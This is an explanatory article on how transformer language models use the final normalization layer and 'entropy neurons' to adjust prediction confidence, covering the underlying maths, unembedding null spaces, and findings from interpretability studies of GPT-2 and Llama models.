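# How language models use the final normalization layer to control confidence, and what happens when it is removed

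## What does the final normalization layer do to a model's predictions?

A transformer language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position in the text, the model builds a long vector of numbers, uses it to compute a score for every possible next token, and converts the scores into probabilities. Before computing the scores, it divides the vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Engineers added this step, called the final normalization, to keep training stable, but it also affects the trained model's confidence. If part of the network lengthens the vector without changing the components used to compute the scores, the normalization shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The most likely token stays the most likely, but its probability falls. Interpretability researchers,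 who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have found neurons that work this way. Others have fine-tuned models to run without any normalization, which raises the question of what those neurons do once it is gone.

### From the residual stream to probabilities

The vector in question is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list of learned numbers for the token at that position, and each component of the network then adds its own output to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately, through thousands of small units, the neurons. Because components only ever add, the final value $x$ of the residual stream is a plain sum of their outputs $c_i$, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, set out:

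$$x = \sum_i c_i$$

In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, $x$ has 768 entries, while the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per token, gets from the first number to the second. It produces one score per token, the logit $\ell_t$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

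The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them. This is why Rushing and Nanda shift the logits to an average of zero before comparing them.

The final normalization sits between $x$ and the unembedding. (Similar layers also stand in front of each attention and MLP layer, but they play little part in what follows.) It comes in two common versions. The older is LayerNorm, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*:

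$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m(x)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance across the $d$ entries of $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned weight and bias, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that models could do without the mean subtraction, and dropped it to save time. Their RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, also has no bias:

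$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma$$

The denominator in each formula is the final scale, written $s$ from here on. When the entries of $x$ average zero, their variance equals their mean square, so the two denominators are equal.

### What folds away and what does not

Most of LayerNorm is linear, and adjacent linear steps can be merged into one. The learned weight $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are easy to merge into the unembedding step. Since $W_U(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta)$ equals $(W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,\hat{x} + W_U\beta$, one can multiply $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix $W_U$ once and store $W_U\beta$ as a constant. Interpretability researchers call this folding and routinely do it before they study a model's weights.

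Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, show that subtracting the mean is a projection: it removes the part of $x$ that points along the all-ones vector and keeps the rest. Because the projection is linear, it can be folded into the weights of the components that produce $x$. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, prove that this is exact. If every component that adds to the residual stream has centred output weights, each output always has mean zero, and so does their sum. RMSNorm can then replace LayerNorm without changing the model's predictions. Guo, Yue and colleagues report speed gains of 2% to 12% from this replacement. The two kinds of normalization are therefore close to interchangeable in their effect on confidence.

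No fixed matrix can replace the division by $s$, because the division isn't linear. If $x$ doubles, $s$ doubles too and $x/s$ stays the same, whereas a linear map would double its output. Batch normalization, an older method, avoids this problem because at inference time it divides by constants, which are averages stored during training. LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute a new $s$ at every token position. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) identifies this division as the step that folding cannot remove.

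With everything else folded in, the whole path from residual stream to logit fits on one line:

$$\ell_t = \frac{w_t \cdot x}{s} + b_t, \qquad s \approx \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $w_t$ is the folded unembedding row for token $t$, $b_t$ is its leftover bias, and $x$ now has zero mean if the model uses LayerNorm. The numerator splits neatly into one term per component. The denominator does not split, because it depends on the length of the sum.

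### The final scale as a temperature

If we ignore the biases and define $z_t = w_t \cdot x$, then $\ell_t = z_t/s$. The "temperature" setting that makes a chatbot's output more or less random also divides every logit by a number before the softmax. Raising $s$ while the $z_t$ stay the same therefore has exactly the same effect as raising the temperature.

Two things follow. The log of the odds between any two tokens is $(z_t - z_u)/s$, which moves toward zero as $s$ grows but never changes sign, so the ranking of the tokens survives. And the distribution spreads out. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

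$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. Its maximum, when all tokens are equally likely, is about 10.8 in natural-log units for GPT-2's vocabulary. For three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are roughly 87%, 12% and 2%, and the entropy is 0.44. Halving the logits keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9% and raises the entropy to 0.83.

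That entropy always rises takes a few lines to prove. Put $a = 1/s$ and $Z = \sum_u e^{a z_u}$. Then $\log p_t = a z_t - \log Z$, and so $H = \log Z - a\,\mathbb{E}[z]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average under the model's own probabilities. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[z]$, and the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the variance of $z$. The $\mathbb{E}[z]$ terms cancel, leaving

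$$\frac{dH}{da} = -a\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

which is negative unless all the $z_t$ are equal. A larger $s$ means a smaller $a$, hence more entropy.

With biases, the scale does not quite act as a temperature, because it divides $z_t$ but not $b_t$. As $s$ grows, the logits move toward the biases instead of toward zero, and two tokens can swap places if the bias favours the one with the lower $z$. RMSNorm has no bias, so the scale acts exactly as a temperature in a model that uses RMSNorm and has no unembedding bias.

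Doubling the entire residual stream leaves the model's confidence unchanged, because the $z_t$ double along with $s$. Confidence falls when the vector gains length in directions nearly orthogonal to the unembedding rows. Entropy neurons are neurons in the last MLP layer that lower confidence this way, through large output weights in those directions.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that entropy is only a stand-in for confidence. It also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives predictions a probability of 70%, about 70% of them turn out right. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate. Entropy can be computed from the model's output alone, but measuring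 calibration also requires the right answers. Raising the temperature should improve the calibration of an overconfident model, but it makes an underconfident model's calibration worse.

### A ceiling on the logits

Normalization also limits how large a logit can get. For LayerNorm, Brody, Alon and Yahav give the key step in one line: the mean-subtracted vector has length $\sqrt{d}$ times its standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves a vector of length exactly $\sqrt{d}$. With $\epsilon$ in the denominator the length comes out slightly smaller, and Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, accordingly treats $\sqrt{d}$ as an upper limit. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

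$$\ell_t \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert w_t \rVert + b_t$$

In GPT-2 Small, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 27.7. If a token's folded row had length 1, its score could be at most $\sqrt{d}$ plus its bias, and it would reach that maximum only if the residual stream pointed exactly along the row.

Since softmax ignores constants, a limit on single logits does not quite amount to a limit on confidence. The same argument applied to the difference of two rows does:

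$$\ell_t - \ell_u \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert w_t - w_u \rVert + b_t - b_u$$

The odds of one token against another therefore have a maximum fixed by the weights, though it may well be too high to matter on ordinary text. This maximum exists only because $s$ grows with $x$. If $s$ were replaced with a constant, a residual stream with a large enough norm could make the odds arbitrarily high.

There is good evidence that real models fit this geometry closely. Vectors of fixed length lie on a sphere, and the unembedding stretches that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, so all of a model's logits should lie on one ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) used this to trace outputs to their source in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. They took outputs from several open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, and measured the distance to each model's ellipse.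 The model that produced the output was always the closest, by several orders of magnitude. The paper also found that in two models, with 64 and 4,096 dimensions, the normalized vectors clustered just under the maximum length, more tightly in the larger model, so $\epsilon$ can be ignored for most purposes.

### Measuring what one component contributes

To find out what a component does, researchers often ablate it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and watching how the predictions change. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation with its output on an unrelated text. Rushing and Nanda warn that all three can push a model into internal states that no real input would produce, and that zero ablation disturbs the norm of the residual stream the most.

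Direct logit attribution takes less compute and requires no intervention. One runs the model, records $s$, and assigns to component $i$ the amount $(w_t \cdot c_i)/s$ of token $t$'s logit. These amounts, plus the bias, add up exactly to the logit. But they don't reliably predict the effect of removing a component, because removing $c_i$ changes $x$, which changes $s$ and therefore every other component's amount.

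A component's direct logit attribution can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the normalization scales it to length 1, and the unembedding row for some token is $(10, 0)$. If the stream is $(3, 4)$, its length is 5 and the token's logit is $10 \times 3/5 = 6$. Direct logit attribution assigns zero to a component that supplied $(0, 4)$, because the row's second entry is 0. But removing that component leaves $(3, 0)$, which has length 3, and the logit rises from 6 to 10.

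Interpretability researchers still most often handle LayerNorm by "freezing" it, or holding $s$ constant, according to Baroni and colleagues. With $s$ frozen, the map from the residual stream to the logits is linear, so each component makes its own contribution to the logits. Rushing and Nanda also suggest freezing during ablations as one way to keep the model near its normal operating range. A component with 5% of the stream's length can change $s$ by at most 5%, so the approximation seems harmless for small components, but I would not rely on that too heavily.

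If $s$ falls by 5%, a gap of ten logits grows by about half a logit, which can easily exceed the component's own entry. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found an average error about half the size of the effect.

The two ways of measuring need separate names. The **fixed-scale effect** of a component is the change in the output when one alters the component and holds $s$ at its original value. The **recomputed-scale effect** is the change when $s$ responds. In the toy case the first is zero and the second is a rise of 4. Published papers use "direct effect" for both:

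| | Scale held fixed | Scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | direct effect | total effect |
| Rushing and Nanda | direct effect | part of the change in the logit after ablation |
| Baroni and colleagues | direct logit attribution | direct effect |

The middle row has no exact match on the right because Rushing and Nanda ablate attention heads and let both later components and the scale $s$ change in response. Stolfo and colleagues study neurons in the last MLP layer, where only the normalization and the unembedding remain downstream, so a neuron's total effect consists only of its own contribution and the response of $s$. Baroni and colleagues also prevent later components from responding, but for any component, by subtracting its output from the final residual stream after all the layers have run.

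The two studies also measure effects in different units. Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its mean and record the absolute change in the loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Baroni and colleagues remove a component's output entirely and record the change in the correct token's logit. Adding the same amount to every logit would change the correct token's logit but not the loss.

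## How can a neuron lower confidence without changing the prediction?

Each neuron in an MLP layer computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the last layer, so a neuron there can affect only the prediction of the next token. In GPT-2, a few of the last-layer neurons with the largest output weights hardly change the logits, although one would expect them to change the logits the most.

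Developers usually train models with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Each weight shrinks a little at every step unless it lowers the loss enough to make up for the penalty, so large weights that did nothing should have shrunk to nearly zero.

### How researchers found these neurons

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) came across such neurons while building a tool that draws a model's computation as a graph. They ran GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, on 100 factual prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active on more than 85% of the prompts.

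These always-active neurons had unusually large output weights. To see which tokens they favoured, Katz and Belinkov passed the weights through the final normalization, the unembedding and the softmax. The resulting probabilities were closer to uniform than for a typical neuron. Since the normalization brings every vector to about the same length, the difference must come from the direction of the weights, which has little effect on the logits.

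Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons act as regularizers, or as a bias that adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream every time. They didn't test this by intervening on the neurons, and their prompts were poorly suited to revealing a link with confidence because the model answered them all correctly.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found the same kind of neuron with a different method. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so they reasoned that neurons with large weights are probably important, and ranked the neurons of a GPT-2 Medium replica by weight size. Most of the top-ranked neurons were of little interest because they mainly responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text. The fifteenth was neuron 945 in the last layer, whose effect on the logits had the lowest variance of any neuron in the model.

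Variance is the right thing to measure here because the softmax ignores constants. Multiplying the neuron's output weights $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ by the unembedding gives its effect on each token's logit, and the variance of those effects across the vocabulary shows how far the neuron favours some tokens over others. Stolfo and colleagues also divide by the lengths of the vectors, so that only direction counts:

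$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\mathrm{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{w_t \cdot w_{\mathrm{out}}}{\lVert w_t\rVert\,\lVert w_{\mathrm{out}}\rVert}\right)$$

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that neuron 945, which they named an entropy neuron, works through the final normalization and has an effect much like raising the temperature. To test this, they fixed its activation at a series of values and recorded the effect on the output. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding any with very large weights or very low logit variance. As they raised the activation of neuron 945, the final normalization scale rose steeply and so did the average entropy, while the rank of the correct token barely changed.

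The rise in the final scale is unsurprising in itself, because any neuron with large enough weights lengthens the residual stream, and the comparison group had no such neurons. Neuron 945 stands out because it raised the scale without changing the ranking. The experiment shows only what the neuron can do when someone sets its activation by hand. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model may not use it this way on ordinary text.

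### The rescaling, step by step

Suppose the residual stream $x$ has length $r$, and a neuron adds a vector of length $a$ to it. Write the addition as $a u$, where $u$ has length 1. Assume that $u$ is orthogonal to every unembedding row, which makes it an unread direction, and for now also orthogonal to $x$. The numerator of each logit doesn't change:

$$w_t \cdot (x + a u) = w_t \cdot x + a\,(w_t \cdot u) = w_t \cdot x$$

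The length does change, by Pythagoras:

$$\lVert x + a u \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + a^2}$$

The final scale is proportional to the length, so, leaving biases aside, every logit shrinks by the same factor $k$:

$$\ell_t' = k\,\ell_t, \qquad k = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + a^2}}$$

The three tokens from the previous section have logits of 4, 2 and 0. If the residual stream has length 10 and a neuron adds 7.5 in an unread direction, the new length is $\sqrt{100 + 56.25} = 12.5$, so $k$ is 0.8.

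| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual stream | 10 | 12.5 |
| Logits | 4, 2, 0 | 3.2, 1.6, 0 |
| Probabilities | 87%, 12%, 2% | 80%, 16%, 3% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Loss if the first token is correct | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Loss if the second token is correct | 2.14 | 1.82 |
| Loss if the third token is correct | 4.14 | 3.42 |

The formula also suggests why the weights have to be large: a neuron with ordinary weights would have almost no effect this way. When $a$ is small compared with $r$, the factor is about $1 - a^2/2r^2$, so the effect grows with the square of the added length. Adding a tenth of the stream's length shrinks the logits by only 0.5%, adding half shrinks them by 11%, and adding the full length shrinks them by 29%.

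Real models don't match this derivation exactly. GPT-2's unembedding matrix has many more rows than the residual stream has entries, so in general no direction is orthogonal to every row, but the matrix's singular values show that some directions are nearly orthogonal to all of them. LayerNorm also discards any component along the all-ones vector, so Gurnee and colleagues removed that component from the output weights before analysing them.

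The rescaling also leaves GPT-2's token biases unchanged. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses these biases as a statistic related to how likely the model is to generate each token.

### Why the neuron can't just change the logits

A neuron cannot reliably lower confidence by directly reducing the logits of likely tokens and raising those of unlikely ones, because its output weights are fixed while the likely tokens differ between contexts. If it raises token A's logit more than token B's, it can change the prediction from B to A in contexts where B is only slightly ahead. The only fixed change to the logits that can never alter the prediction is adding the same amount to all of them, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

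Temperature scaling multiplies every logit by the same positive number. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that, among adjustments that multiply the vector of logits by a matrix and add a constant vector, it is the only one that preserves the top prediction for all possible logits, apart from changes that the softmax ignores. A neuron can only add a vector, but dividing by the final scale lets it apply temperature scaling.

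Mattei and Loureiro also show that raising the temperature, which shrinks the logits, increases many measures of uncertainty besides Shannon entropy, the kind used here. It also lowers the probability of the top token unless all the logits are equal. These results apply to one prediction at a time. For generated text, they construct a toy two-token model in which raising the temperature at each step sometimes lowers the entropy of the pair, because a different first token can make the second much easier to predict.

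### When lower confidence reduces the loss

In the table, the loss rises if the first token is correct and falls if either of the others is. The general rule follows from two formulas in Mattei and Loureiro. If all logits shrink by a factor $k$, the loss on the correct token $y$ is

$$L_y(k) = \log \sum_u e^{k \ell_u} - k\,\ell_y$$

and its derivative is

$$\frac{dL_y}{dk} = \mathbb{E}_k[\ell] - \ell_y$$

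where $\mathbb{E}_k[\ell]$ is the average of the original logits under the model's probabilities after the rescaling. A slight shrinking therefore raises the loss if the correct token's logit is above this average and lowers it if the logit is below. In the example the average starts at 3.70, because the model gives most of its probability to the first token. Only that token, at 4, is above it.

A model that regularly lowers its confidence thus pays a little on the many tokens it gets right and saves a lot on the few it gets badly wrong. Whether this is worth it depends on how often it is wrong. The entropy is the loss that the model would have on average if the correct tokens turned up as often as its own probabilities imply. Subtracting the entropy $H$ from the loss gives

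$$L_y(k) - H(k) = k\left(\mathbb{E}_k[\ell] - \ell_y\right)$$

which is $k$ times the derivative above. Averaged over many predictions, then, shrinking the logits slightly reduces the loss exactly when the average loss is higher than the average entropy, meaning that the model does worse than its own probabilities imply.

In the three-token example, if the tokens turn up 87%, 12% and 2% of the time, the model is already as accurate as it can be, and the extra length raises the average loss from 0.44 to 0.46. If the true frequencies are 70%, 20% and 10%, the model is overconfident, and the same extra length lowers the average loss from 0.94 to 0.86. Gurnee and colleagues found in their experiment that raising the entropy neuron's activation increased the loss when the model had been underconfident and decreased it when the model had been overconfident.

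Engineers who calibrate a model with temperature scaling usually pick one temperature for all inputs, though Mattei and Loureiro mention several projects in which a neural network sets the temperature for each input. An entropy neuron can similarly adjust confidence for each input from inside the model, because its activation depends on the context.

### Why the same neuron can also raise confidence

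So far the residual stream has had no component along the unread direction. Let $c = x \cdot u$ be the component that it already has there, whether from other neurons, attention heads or earlier layers. The length after the addition is then

$$\lVert x + a u \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + 2ac + a^2}$$

The cross term $2ac$ can be positive or negative. If $c$ is below $-a/2$, the cross term is negative and larger in magnitude than $a^2$, so the stream gets shorter. The final scale then falls, which makes the logits larger and the model more confident.

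Suppose the stream again has length 10, but its component along the unread direction is $c = -6$. A neuron that adds 6 along this direction cancels the component. The length drops to $\sqrt{100 - 72 + 36} = 8$, and the logits go from 4, 2 and 0 to 5, 2.5 and 0. The top probability rises from 87% to 92%, and the entropy falls from 0.44 to 0.30. If the neuron adds 12, the component becomes $+6$, and the length and logits return to their original values. As the neuron's activation rises, entropy therefore falls until the neuron adds 6, then rises. The neuron lowers confidence only when it adds more than 12.

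This could explain a result that puzzled Gurnee and colleagues. Raising the activation of neuron 945 increased entropy on average but decreased it in some cases, and they concluded that the true mechanism might be more complicated. If the stream already pointed the other way in those cases, entropy would decrease without any further mechanism, but they did not report checking the component.

Neuron 2882 in the second-to-last layer has the opposite effect to neuron 945. Its output weights are large and point in almost exactly the opposite direction, with a cosine of −0.886 (−1 would be exactly opposite). Raising its activation lowered both the final scale and the average entropy, so it is called an anti-entropy neuron. A replica of GPT-2 Small had a pair with an even stronger contrast.

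If neuron 2882 raises confidence through the normalization, the stream must usually already have a sizeable component in the direction of neuron 945, so that writing in the opposite direction shortens the stream. Without that component, both neurons would lengthen the stream and lower confidence, because $a^2$ is positive whichever way the vector points. Neuron 2882 is one layer earlier, so it could also have some of its effect by changing what the last layer computes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may maintain one or more "global uncertainty directions", which different components can lengthen or shorten.

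GPT-2's activation function, the GELU, never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron can add a lot in the direction of its output weights but very little in the opposite direction. A model therefore needs two neurons to make large changes in both directions.

A small addition in the unread direction shrinks the logits much more when the vector already has a component in that direction. If the vector has length 10 and no such component, adding 1 shrinks the logits by 0.5%. If it has the same length but already has a component of 6, adding 1 shrinks them by 5.9%, about twelve times as much. This suggests a way to reconcile the two early accounts. The nearly always active neurons that Katz and Belinkov described could supply a fairly constant component, and other neurons could then raise or lower confidence with smaller changes. No experiment described here tests that idea, and the two teams studied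 separately trained models, so their neurons can't be matched one to one.

Large output weights are part of the usual description of entropy neurons, but they are not a reliable mark of one in every model. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) selected entropy neurons by low logit variance and by how much of their output lies in the effective null space, without requiring large weights. The selected neurons had larger output weights than the rest in GPT-2 but smaller ones in Llama-3-8B. The length a neuron adds to the residual stream is its activation times the length of its output weights, so small weights could be enough to lower confidence if the activation is high, or if the stream already has a large component in the same direction.

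The direction of the effect also varies among GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages that repeat themselves, where it becomes very confident, and held one neuron at a time at its average activation from the first time through the passage. Holding neuron 2378 in the last layer fixed reduced entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering confidence. Doing the same to neuron 584 or 2123 in that layer raised entropy slightly, so on these passages their change in activation had been raising confidence a little. The direction of a neuron's effect therefore depends on its activation and on what the rest of the network has added along the same direction, as well as on its output weights.

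### What changes with a fixed divisor

All of this depends on the final scale responding to the length of the stream. Baroni and colleagues replace LayerNorm with a version that still subtracts the mean and applies the learned weight and bias, but divides by a constant $\bar{s}$. The constant is the standard deviation of the residual stream, averaged over all tokens in a batch of training text and frozen at the moment of replacement. With the same addition in an unread direction, the logit is now

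$$\ell_t' = \frac{w_t \cdot (x + a u)}{\bar{s}} + b_t = \frac{w_t \cdot x}{\bar{s}} + b_t = \ell_t$$

In the worked example, the stream's length still grows from 10 to 12.5, but the logits stay at 4, 2 and 0 because the formula no longer includes that length. The cross term makes no difference for the same reason. The neuron's recomputed-scale effect now equals its fixed-scale effect, which is zero.

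To lower confidence in a model whose normalization divisor is fixed, a component has to scale down the part of the residual stream that the unembedding reads. A single neuron can't do this in every context, because it always adds a multiple of the same vector. Other parts of the network might take over, but the entropy neurons should stop mattering. Baroni and colleagues found this in a GPT-2 Medium with fixed divisors, where setting three entropy neurons to their average activation no longer changed the loss.

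## Does the unembedding really ignore some directions?

Entropy neurons depend on directions in the residual stream along which they can add length while barely changing the logits. GPT-2's architecture does not guarantee that useful directions of this kind exist, but GPT-2 Small has about a dozen after training. In many other models, no sharp boundary separates these directions from the rest.

### Ranking directions by how far they move the logits

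Researchers look for these directions with the singular value decomposition, which splits the effect of a matrix into independent parts. For the unembedding $W$, each part links one direction $v_i$ in the residual stream to one fixed pattern of logit changes. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the length of the logit change when the normalized stream moves by one unit along $v_i$. The directions are orthogonal to each other, and so are the patterns. If the stream moves by $\delta$, the logits therefore move by a total length of

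$$\lVert W\delta \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot\delta)^2}$$

A vocabulary of three tokens might have unembedding rows $(3, 0.1)$, $(-3, 0.1)$ and $(0, -0.2)$. A one-unit step along the first axis changes the logits by 3, −3 and 0, a change of length 4.2. The same step along the second axis changes them by 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, a change of length 0.24. These lengths are the two singular values of the unembedding matrix. A neuron that writes along the second axis lengthens the residual stream vector but hardly changes the logits.

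Before decomposing GPT-2 Small's unembedding, Stolfo and colleagues folded in the normalization's learned weight. They also subtracted each column's average over the vocabulary, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output. The 768 singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, drop sharply towards zero at around number 755. The six entropy neurons in their study write almost exclusively along the directions after the drop. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space, because the singular values in a true null space would be exactly zero.

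*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reports something very similar in the same model, GPT-2 Small. The paper describes an attack that works out the width of a model's residual stream from its outputs. The attack was almost exact on every model except GPT-2 Small, for which it gave 757 instead of 768. Over 10,000 queries, GPT-2 Small's final activations covered only 757 directions at the default numerical precision. At higher precision they covered all 768, but the last dozen or so singular values were far smaller than the others. These singular values describe the activations, not the unembedding matrix, so the result supports the finding of Stolfo and colleagues without replicating it. The attack's success on other models also suggests that such a sharp drop is unusual.

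### Two scores for finding entropy neurons

LogitVar, the score from the previous section, is the variance of a neuron's effect across the vocabulary, after dividing by the lengths of the vectors. Stolfo and colleagues add a score based on the singular directions. It is the share of the length of a neuron's output weights that lies in the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\mathsf T} w_{\mathrm{out}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\mathrm{out}} \rVert}$$

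The columns of $V_0$ are those $k$ directions. A neuron that writes only in the effective null space has a $\rho$ of 1. High values can be slightly misleading because $\rho$ compares lengths. By Pythagoras, a neuron with a $\rho$ of 0.9 still has a component outside the null space that is 44% as long as its full output vector.

The scores are closely related. Without the division by the length of each unembedding row, the LogitVar of a neuron that writes in the unit direction $\hat{w}$ would be

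$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot\hat{w})^2$$

where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. LogitVar thus weights each direction by its squared singular value, whereas $\rho$ treats the bottom $k$ directions as null and all the others as equally important.

Both scores require an arbitrary choice. LogitVar requires choosing how many low-scoring neurons to count. Stolfo and colleagues studied six in GPT-2 Small, while *INTRYGUE* (2026), which estimates the uncertainty of models that answer from retrieved documents, takes the 15 lowest. Computing $\rho$ requires choosing $k$. Stolfo and colleagues used 12 for GPT-2 Small, where a drop in the singular values suggests a natural value, and 40 for LLaMA2 7B, about 1% of its directions. *Context Copying Modulation* also placed the boundary at a drop in the singular values, but counted 40 null directions in GPT-2 Small.

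| Study | Model | $k$ | Share of all directions | $\rho$ of a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 1.6% | about 0.12 |
| *Context Copying Modulation* | GPT-2 Small | 40 | 5.2% | about 0.23 |
| Stolfo and colleagues | LLaMA2 7B | 40 | 1.0% | about 0.10 |
| *Context Copying Modulation* | Llama-3-8B | 96 | 2.3% | about 0.15 |

The last column is approximately $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $d$ is the number of directions. Raising $k$ can only raise $\rho$, so values of $\rho$ from studies that use different $k$ are not directly comparable.

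A component in the effective null space does not necessarily regulate confidence. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) applied a score similar to $\rho$, using the last 10 singular directions, to the units of a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the residual stream into many components, of which only a few should be active at a time. Of the units for layer 25, 99.6% scored below 0.2. Three quarters of the rest were active on more than a tenth of tokens, so the stream regularly carries something in these directions.

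Removing the information along one of these directions lowered the entropy of the predictions, but the drop was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the final scale. Some other units in the same subspace had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these units carry the signal behind attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the attention whatever their meaning. Nicola Cancedda had earlier linked the bottom singular directions to attention sinks by using "spectral filters" to remove those directions inside LLaMA-2 models.

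### The direction that LayerNorm discards

Every model with LayerNorm has at least one null direction, whatever the model has learned. LayerNorm removes the residual stream's component along the all-ones vector, so the folded unembedding has a singular value of exactly zero for that direction.

Entropy neurons can't affect the final scale by writing along the all-ones direction, because LayerNorm removes that component before computing the scale. Stolfo and colleagues therefore remove the all-ones component from each neuron's output weights so that it doesn't inflate $\rho$. In a model with RMSNorm, this component does count towards the scale.

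The missing direction shows up in a model's outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* collected logits from many queries, subtracted their average and computed the singular values. The last singular value dropped in GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but not in LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. It also dropped in ada and babbage, two OpenAI models that could be queried but not inspected.

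### Does dropout create the null space?

It is unclear why training leaves other directions almost unused. Stolfo and colleagues suspect dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropout favours storing information redundantly. They expected this redundancy to produce linear dependencies in the unembedding, and so a null space.

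Their only test compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small research model, that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the gap was largest for the smallest ten or so. This fits the hypothesis, but it is one pair of small models, and Stolfo and colleagues did not report how many entropy neurons each version had. They note that entropy neurons may well exist in models trained without dropout.

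Other training settings matter too. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with different batch sizes, learning rates and amounts of weight decay, but did not vary dropout. They measured the unembedding's effective rank, which is high when the singular values are similar in size and low when a few dominate. The effective rank rose with larger batches and fell with less weight decay, even though one might expect weight decay to lower it by shrinking directions that the model doesn't need.

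Comparing models that differ in several of these settings therefore can't show what dropout does. Effective rank is also too coarse to detect a null space like GPT-2 Small's. If all 768 singular values were equal, setting 12 of them to zero would lower the effective rank by only 1.6%.

### How a small logit change can have a large effect

Singular values, LogitVar and $\rho$ weight every token in the vocabulary equally, but the prediction depends mostly on the few tokens that have a realistic chance of coming next.

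Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and a change to the stream raises one token's logit by 1 and lowers another's by 1. The logit change has length 1.4 and multiplies the odds between those two tokens by 7.4. Moving every logit up or down by 0.1 gives a logit change of length 22, but changes no pair's odds by more than a factor of 1.22. If the two tokens are the leading candidates, the shorter logit change matters far more.

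Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found this pattern in ten models. Seven were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the others were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. GPT-2 was not tested. Xu divided each model's singular directions into twenty equal bands and focused on the 5% with the smallest singular values, which is 205 of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B.

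For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu replaced the final state's component in the bottom band with its average over a separate set of documents. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in random subspaces of equal size, rescaling each random change to the length of the bottom-band change. Xu kept the final scale fixed throughout, so the measured effects exclude the rescaling that entropy neurons rely on.

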